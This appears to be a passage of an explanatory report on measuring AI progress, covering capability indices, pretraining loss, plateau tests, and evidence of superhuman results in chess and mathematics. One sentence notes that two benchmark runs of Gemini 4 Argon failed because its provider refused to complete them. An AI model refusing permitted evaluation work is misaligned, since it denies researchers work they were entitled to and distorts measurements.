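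Tracking only the best score at any time can also hide individual developers' progress. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun that year, that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's alone. Anthropic's scores accelerated by a similar factor in late 2025 and then caught up. A steady overall trend can therefore consist of separate bursts from different developers, and it can hide one developer's plateau if another takes the lead.

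### How the scale changes the shape

Whether growth looks steady, slowing or accelerating depends on the scale. The table shows four imaginary models whose capabilities, C, rise in equal steps. The next two columns apply simple formulas to the same numbers. The last uses Ho and colleagues' conversion from capability to task length, measured by how long the task takes people:

task length in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

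| Capability C | 1 − exp(−C) | exp(C) | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 25 seconds |
| 2 | 0.86 | 7.4 | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 0.95 | 20.1 | 11 hours |
| 4 | 0.98 | 54.6 | 440 hours |

All four columns describe the same models and rank them in the same order, although the second looks like a plateau and the last two look like accelerations. Two models that are equal on one of these scales are equal on all of them, so the claim that models have *stopped* improving does not depend on the scale, but the claim that improvement is *slowing* does. These claims are easy to confuse in practice because measurement error can hide small improvements. If the values in the second column were uncertain by 0.03, nobody could tell the last two models apart.

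Converting capability scores to task lengths makes a large difference for real models too. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 corresponds to a task length of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 to about 3 hours. Another increase of the same size would bring the task length to about 145 hours. Growth of 0.55 units a year is linear on the capability scale, but it multiplies task length by 7.6 every year.

Using a scale to make claims about pace requires showing that equal steps on it mean equal amounts of something that matters. Epoch AI says that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on its index. The scores cannot confirm this, because the spacing between models depends partly on the S-shaped curve assumed in building the index, and other curves also fit the scores.

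Task length arguably has more meaningful units, since an hour is the same amount of time anywhere on the scale. It suits questions about how much work a model could take over if the test tasks resemble that work, but they may not. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from index scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap suggests that the conversion from scores to task lengths, which is based on software benchmarks, does not carry over to messier work.

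Even an accurate task length would not show whether a model is better than people. A model that can complete tasks that take people three hours may do them better or worse than people do. Completing tasks twice as long also does not imply twice the ability, because a long task may be several easy ones in a row.

### How changing tests create false trends

The benchmarks in an index change over time, which can change how fast the index grows even if models improve steadily. Suppose that models steadily gain 2 units a year in mathematics and 0.2 in visual common sense. An index that weights the two equally rises by 1.1 a year. If the mathematics tests saturate and nobody replaces them, later models differ only on the visual tests, and growth appears to fall to 0.2. If designers add only mathematics tests instead, growth appears to rise to 2.

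The choice of tests may explain why two real indices disagree. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares Epoch's index with one that Anthropic maintains. He had not been able to get a clear explanation for the difference, but his best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while progress in mathematics drives more of Epoch's index at the top end.

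Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, provides firmer evidence that changing the benchmarks in an index can change how fast models appear to improve without much changing their ranking. He built a capability scale to measure how fast AI prices have fallen for a given quality. He then refitted it without six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, because their results suggested that the answers might have leaked into training data. The models' ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But under two of his three statistical treatments, the part of the price fall that he attributed to rising capability dropped by about half.

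A new benchmark on which every model does badly can also create a false trend. Ho and colleagues think their index probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests. The estimated difficulty depends on the test's slope, which is uncertain when scores are low. Suppose a model with capability 2 scores 5% on a new test. The test's difficulty is about 3.5 if its slope is 2, and about 4.9 if its slope is 1. A slightly weaker model, with capability 1.5, would score 1.9% in the first case and 3.1% in the second, a difference of roughly one correct answer on a test of 100 questions.

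When a later model scores 50% on this test, its capability equals the test's difficulty, so it has gained either 1.5 or 2.9 units, depending on which slope the index used. If the index used the wrong slope and overestimated the difficulty, the new model's gain looks too large. As more models get middling scores, the fit corrects the difficulty and the apparent gain shrinks. Someone who compared the new model's original value with its successors' corrected values could see a plateau even if the successors were better. Comparing values from a single fit avoids this mistake. Any one test also has less influence when the newest models have middling scores on several others.

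### Pretraining loss

Developers can also track progress without benchmarks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss is better, and no test designer has to decide what counts as difficult.

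In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's loss figures, which came from testing 13 models on unseen code from OpenAI. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that developers should use loss as a common measure of progress and base shared safety standards partly on it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If a model typically gave the correct token a probability of 50%, a year at the earlier pace would raise this to 51%, and a year at the later pace to 58%.

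It is uncertain how long the faster pace will last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this view, part of the steep fall is catching up. Mowshowitz (2026) also cautions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the set of unseen code is small. He still doubts that the acceleration is an artefact. The figures are good evidence that pretraining at OpenAI had not reached a limit in 2026, even if the exact ratio of 7.1 is not reliable.

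But loss is a poor guide to what finished models can do. Mowshowitz points out that it barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Over the same period, Epoch's index rose from 126 to 153. Loss would therefore have suggested a plateau during one of the fastest periods of improvement on record. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a similar example. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own falling loss curve, notes that loss does not reflect that stage at all.

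The mismatch reversed in 2026, when loss began to fall much faster but Epoch's index and a similar one from METR showed no matching change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Two models that predict text equally well could then get very different results from a long chain of reasoning.

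The loss scale also has no useful human level. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models of the time. By that standard, models were superhuman before they could reliably do school mathematics. Loss must level off too, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The lowest achievable loss depends on the text, and reaching it would not show how the model compares with people at other tasks.

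### What a real plateau would look like

Convincing evidence of a plateau near human level would have to come from several tests that are proven to measure ability above that level. Designers could prove this by checking the answer keys and including questions that people can rarely solve but that were built from known answers. They would then test a series of models, each with more computing power and better training than the last, and give every model enough time and suitable tools. If scores flattened only because a developer had stopped spending on an ability, they would show little about what models could reach.

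Models' scores would also have to level off at the same point relative to human scores on different tests of the same ability. Suppose experts score 60% on one test and 30% on a harder one. If the ability had levelled off at expert level, successive models would stay near 60% on the first test and 30% on the second. If they levelled off at 95% and 90% instead, they would be well above the experts on both tests, and faulty questions would be a more likely cause of the plateau.

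Such a series must also cover enough time, as well as use good tests. Claude Fable 5's index value has a 90% interval from about 159 to 166, which implies a typical error of 2 points. If two models have independent errors of that size, their difference has a typical error of about 2.8 points. Even if progress continued at the usual 14 points a year, models released less than about five months apart could therefore have equal scores by chance. In the summer of 2026, no model in Epoch's data beat Fable 5 for nearly three months after its release. That was too short to count as a plateau, and by November the record was more than 11 points higher.

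Measurement may also get worse as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A plateau is most likely in abilities that models learn mainly by imitating people and that computers cannot grade, and these abilities have some of the weakest tests.

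Even a well-measured plateau might be temporary. The loss for OpenAI's models was nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then fell sharply within months. A long run of similar results from one training approach therefore does not show what a better one could achieve.

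## Evidence about a model's strongest abilities

A model whose average score is near human level may still have some abilities well above it, and one sound example is enough to show that it does. The best things models have done are therefore better evidence than averages of how strong a model's best ability is.

A superhuman result is a sound exception to the claim that a model's abilities stop near human level only if capable people have tried the same task, someone can check the result, and the superhuman part came from the model rather than the people using it.

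### The "no human ceiling" assumption

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that AI capabilities will not stop advancing when they match those of the most capable person at a given task. People find it hard to supervise a system that surpasses them, so Shah and colleagues plan to use AI to help supervise AI. They expect AI eventually to do the vast majority of the thinking in safety research.

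They support the assumption by claiming that AI has already surpassed people at several tasks, that AI systems are becoming more general, and that there is no principled reason for progress to stop at human level.

The evidence for superhuman performance comes from chess, go, shogi, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Most of this evidence is solid, although IBM's *Jeopardy!* system, Watson, won partly by pressing the buzzer faster than its opponents. But these systems are specialised for particular tasks. They show that AI is not inherently limited to human level. They leave open whether general-purpose models trained on human writing are limited in this way.

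Shah and colleagues meant the claim about generality to bridge that gap. They cited OpenAI's o1, a single model that ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and among the top 500 US students in a mathematics olympiad qualifier, but conceded that general systems were still significantly below experts on many tasks. In 2025, then, superhuman abilities were mostly confined to narrow systems, and expecting them in a general model meant extrapolating from two trends. Models have since shown such abilities, at least in mathematics.

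Shah and colleagues call their evidence for the remaining claim "somewhat anecdotal". They searched for principled arguments that progress would stop at human level and found none. They add that superhuman systems often work quite differently from people, and that capability has risen with computing power, which can keep growing. A failed search is weak evidence, and there is at least one serious argument for a ceiling, based on the training data. But a safety plan doesn't need certainty. Elsewhere in the document, they say only that they treat stronger capabilities as "a serious possibility to prepare for", which is much easier to defend than the assumption as they define it.

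They also point out that even if a model's abilities stopped exactly at human level, many copies of it running much faster than human thought could achieve things that no group of people has.

### Chess ratings from separate pools

Chess seems to show exactly how far above people a machine can be. Shah and colleagues compare the best program's Elo rating of 3643 in 2024 with the highest rating that any person has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. The Elo system turns a difference in ratings into an expected score:

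expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

The difference is 761 points, so the program's expected score is 98.8%. Shah and colleagues call this a win rate, but an expected score counts a draw as half a win, so 98.8% could also mean an average of 97.6 wins and 2.4 draws per hundred games.

However, the program's rating comes from CCRL, a list on which programs play other programs, while Carlsen earned his against people. Elo's formula uses only rating differences, so adding 300 points to every program on the list would leave predictions for games between programs unchanged. But it would raise the program's expected score against Carlsen to 99.8%, and subtracting 300 would lower it to 93.4%. Without games between people and programs, the results don't determine how the two scales line up. The capability index has the same problem when different groups of people take different tests.

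Some games of that kind exist. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the program Deep Fritz beat his successor, Vladimir Kramnik, 4 to 2 in 2006. Today's programs are far stronger than Deep Fritz, so the best ones are certainly stronger than every human player, but the evidence doesn't support a figure nearly as precise as 98.8%.

### Problems that experts had left open

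Open problems set a high human baseline because specialists have tried and failed to solve them. In 2026, general-purpose models helped solve many such problems, though how much people contributed varied widely.

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had long wanted a method that finds it in linear time, meaning that the work grows in proportion to the number of links. David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found one in 1995, but it relies on random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle published a method without random choices that missed linear time by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below about 5 for any network anyone could build. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) removed that factor in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They wrote that GPT-6.2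 Astra had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the proof.

The result makes little practical difference because the factor it removes was already tiny. But it is very strong evidence of the model's ability, because the model found what specialists had sought for decades and people did little beyond checking and presenting it. Other papers give models a smaller role. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on a related network problem, acknowledges two OpenAI models for help with the writing and with "some proofs", which could mean anything from a routine lemma to the central idea.

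The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a much more famous case. It states that all zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which the function equals zero), apart from a simple known set, lie on one line. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

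According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the proof's Lean code. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. Several separate programs checked the proof, including two that have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The volunteers finished these checks within about a day, although nobody yet had an explanation of the proof that a mathematician could read.

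Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, a contrast that Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays from *Quanta Magazine*. By Alpöge's account, he had the idea of combining two approaches and led Claude to a setting where they might work. Claude then moved well ahead of him, into areas of number theory that he doesn't know well.

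The proof therefore shows most directly what a mathematician and a model can do together. Claude's contribution was still probably beyond any individual expert, since Alpöge could not have supplied it and nobody else had managed to. Results from single prompts are better evidence of what a model can do alone, though most are less famous.

A problem can also be open because people have not tried very hard. In 2026 an internal Anthropic model found faster methods for several basic computing problems. One of them, 3SUM, is to determine whether a list of numbers contains three that add up to zero. Computer scientists had built a body of theory on the assumption that no faster methods existed. But one of the two researchers who wrote up the proof had tried the same approach with a student years earlier. They tested a few mathematical objects, none of which worked, and described their attempts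 in 2023. A paper from 1982 contained an object that would have worked. The model's advantage over specialists here may have been persistence more than insight.

### The argument from human data

The best argument for a ceiling near human level is that language models learn from what people have written. In pretraining, a model's loss is lowest when it gives each possible next token the probability with which human authors would write it. Writing a better continuation than the original author's does not lower the loss. If training succeeded perfectly, the model would write like a randomly chosen author of similar texts, and with good prompting it might write like the best of them.

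Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg defend a version of this view in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). They argue that AI is backward-looking and imitative, while people can form a theory that existing data do not support and then find evidence for it. Their example is a language model trained in 1633 on everything people had written by then. Most of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so the model would have contradicted Galileo.

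David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect AI to go far beyond people. But in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that imitating people probably cannot by itself produce superhuman intelligence across many important tasks. They conclude that AI systems should learn mostly from their own experience.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Scientists who report the result of an experiment only have to write down what they saw, while a model that predicts the same sentence has to work out what happened. A perfect predictor of human writing would therefore need to know much more than the writers did. This shows that training on human text doesn't, in principle, limit a model to human level. But real models are far from perfect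 predictors, so the argument doesn't show that such training will take them past that level.

### Pooling many people's knowledge

A model that learns from many people can also avoid their individual mistakes. Suppose that in some chess position, players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of three different mistakes 20% of the time. A model that imitates them faithfully will play the best move 40% of the time. If it always chooses the most common move, it will play the best move every time, and so outplay everyone it learned from.

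Edwin Zhang and colleagues showed in *Transcendence* (2024) that a model can play chess better than the players it learned from. They trained a model only on games between players rated up to 1000, and it played at about 1500 when they made it choose its most probable moves. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 made no comparable gain, which the researchers attributed to a lack of variety in the data.

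Pooling fails when most people make the same mistake. If 60% of players prefer the same bad move, a model that always picks the most common move will play it every time, and will do worse than a model that picks each move as often as the players do. Most people also shared the same mistake in Galileo's case, so the reply does not apply to Felin and Holweg's example.

However, knowledge can combine in ways other than voting. A model can draw on nearly all of number theory at once, while no mathematician knows the whole field. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio described the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as using most of the number theory of the last fifty years. No specialist had all the knowledge the proof used, though each piece may have been within some specialist's reach.

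### Learning from results that a computer can check

The argument from human data is much weaker once a model also learns from rewards. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a correct answer, whether or not a person would have written it, so human text becomes a starting point rather than a target. Shah and colleagues note that DeepMind's first superhuman Go program learned partly from human games, but later versions reached the same level by playing only against themselves.

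Mathematics and programming allow something similar, because a computer can check a proof or run a program. A model can also search through thousands of candidate solutions and keep the one that passes the check. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that data that models generate by acting in simulations and the real world may make up for a shortage of human text.

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts, the original models solved at least as many, and often more. This suggests that the training mostly made models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally.

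Those models were small by current standards, and a model can achieve new results just by becoming more reliable at single steps. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the proof about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.99% of the time will complete it in about 90% of attempts.

The argument from human data is still strong where nobody can check an answer quickly. On 25 November 2026 a Stanford physicist published a paper that credits GPT-6 Astra in its acknowledgements and claims to reconcile gravity with quantum theory. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, the physicist Oppenheim (2026) judged that it did not come close. The paper uses a framework that stalled in the 1980s, and in his view it solves none of the major problems that caused this, but avoids some, assumes others away and doesn't mention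 others. A single paper with a human author is weak evidence about the model's limits. But no program could settle the question in a day, as Lean did for the Riemann hypothesis, and none could have supplied a reward for getting it right.

Much valuable work is like this, including choosing research questions, giving political advice and writing novels. Developers can train models on people's ratings of such work, but this rewards what the raters like. The resulting limit could still be above human level, because people can often recognise work that is better than their own. For example, a reader who could never have written *Middlemarch* can still tell that it is better than most novels.

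### Measures without a fixed top

Most benchmarks stop registering improvement soon after models pass people, so measuring a model's peak requires a scale on which better performance always scores higher. Researchers can use ratings from head-to-head play, because the Elo scale has no maximum, but these ratings work only when opponents are of similar strength. A player with a 1,200-point lead would drop about one game point in 1,000 games, and a player with a 1,400-point lead about a third of a game point, so telling the two apart would take many thousands of games. Researchers therefore have good reason to rate strong programs against each other, but as a result those ratings are no longer tied to the human scale. The game can also limit how high ratings go. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as most experts believe, no program can beat a perfect one.

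Language models can compete in the same way when people vote on which of two answers is better. The ratings have no formal maximum, but they stop reflecting ability once voters cannot recognise the better answer.

Another option is to measure how much a model improves on the best existing human solution. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this for 48 tasks from 13 areas of computer science. For all but one, the researchers took the code released with a paper, deleted the paper's contribution and asked AI agents to write something better. Each agent had five hours and could submit any number of versions to a judge, which scored them on a set of development workloads. The agent then chose one version for the final test, which added workloads it had never seen. To pass, this version had to beat the paper's original code on every metric and every workload, by thresholds set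 for each task. On a video-generation task, for example, it had to be at least 4% faster with almost no loss of picture quality.

The best of the twelve agents, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 58% of its runs, while every other agent passed fewer than half. There were 16 tasks that no agent passed. Each pass required beating code that specialists had published, so the results are evidence of performance above an expert baseline on many tasks. But researchers usually write such code to demonstrate an idea rather than to maximize performance, and the agents started from a problem that people had already defined.

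A pass also doesn't show how far above the baseline an agent is. One task concerned private information retrieval, which lets someone look up an entry in a database without the server learning which one. In the authors' version, each reply carries many values that the user doesn't need, because asking for only the right one would reveal an earlier lookup. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced these values with two checksums, a technique from disk storage, which made every reply much smaller without weakening privacy. Most agents passed this task, but no other passing run shrank the replies nearly as much. GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher even though it shrank them far less. Mang and colleagues discovered the checksum idea only by reading the agents' code.

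Scores can hide large margins in other ways. In another task, agents had to compress a language model's working memory of an article as quickly as possible. The score for each article is the share of questions that the model still answers correctly, multiplied by a factor that depends on speed. With every answer correct and a memory no larger than the authors' version produces, the factor gives these scores:

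| Speed compared with the authors' code | Score |
|---|---|
| Same speed | 87.5 |
| 10 times as fast | 91.7 |
| 100 times as fast | 95.8 |
| 1,000 times as fast | 100 |
| 10,000 times as fast | 100 |

A tenfold gain in speed adds about four points, and gains beyond a thousandfold add nothing more. The measurements behind the scores, such as seconds or bytes, are better evidence of a model's strongest abilities because only the problem limits how far they can improve.

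Partial progress on some open problems can also be measured. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians have tried to prove that at least a certain share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. Norman Levinson proved this for a third of them in 1974, and Brian Conrey for two fifths in 1989. When Anthropic asked an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the whole hypothesis, it failed, but it raised the proven share from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two Anthropic mathematicians validated the result. This increase was about three times as large as the total increase people had achieved since Levinson's result. Most open problems have no such measure of partial progress, so a model that solves one has passed the human record, but a failure shows very little about the model's abilities.

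### Why a score is a lower bound

Success on a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may have lacked only time, tools or another attempt. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability, unless leaked answers, luck or faulty marking inflated it. Even careful tests can underestimate ability. Mang and colleagues gave each agent one run per task, and they counted two runs of Gemini 4 Argon as failures because its provider refused to complete them. Such refusals lower the score but do not show that the model could not have done the tasks.

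The researcher who had the old notes on 3SUM measured a large effect of this kind in 2026. She gave two publicly available models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, the 2023 notes, the 1982 paper and another paper that stated some related conjectures. Without internet access, both models refuted the conjectures at the first attempt, Fable in about 20 minutes and Opus in 27. She then gave them the two papers without the notes, and a hint about which objects to use. Both models failed in all three of their attempts. In one of them, Fable wrote that it did not think that approach could lead to a refutation.

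There were few runs, and the models succeeded partly because the notes contained the right approach. But someone who had seen only the failed attempts might have concluded that the problem was beyond these models, even though they could solve it with a few pages of notes. The internal Anthropic model had already found the proof.

More attempts can reveal ability too, provided that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

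chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem may misunderstand it every time. More attempts then help less than they would if they were independent, and a different prompt or tool may help more.

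Mang and colleagues plot each agent's estimated capability at different budgets, counting any run that had not finished within the budget as a failure. This method guarantees that the curves never fall as the budget grows. The curves are still useful for comparing agents, and show DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leading at the smallest budgets and Claude Opus 5.5 at the largest. But they probably underestimate what an agent could do on a small budget, because an agent that knew its limit might have submitted something sooner.

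### Peaks, reliability and breadth

The same formula shows why a model's peak performance is a poor guide to its reliability. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts can settle an open question in mathematics, because a proof checker can reject the 99 failures. The same model would be useless for surgery or answering emergency calls, where failed attempts can't be discarded. Such work depends on how often a model succeeds on a single attempt. Published breakthroughs are nearly worthless for estimating that rate, because developers seldom report how many problems their models tried and failed to solve. This selective reporting doesn't weaken the case against a ceiling, which needs only one success.

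A model's best results are also weak evidence of how broad its abilities are. The most impressive results of 2026 cluster in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where answers are easy to check and a model needs little beyond text. Research jobs involve much else. In the same month that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, none of the models that Epoch AI tested on its own work met the standard it sets for employees. The proof shows that a model's best ability can be far above that of any individual expert in one field, but whether the same model can run an experiment, manage a budget or fold laundry has to be tested separately.
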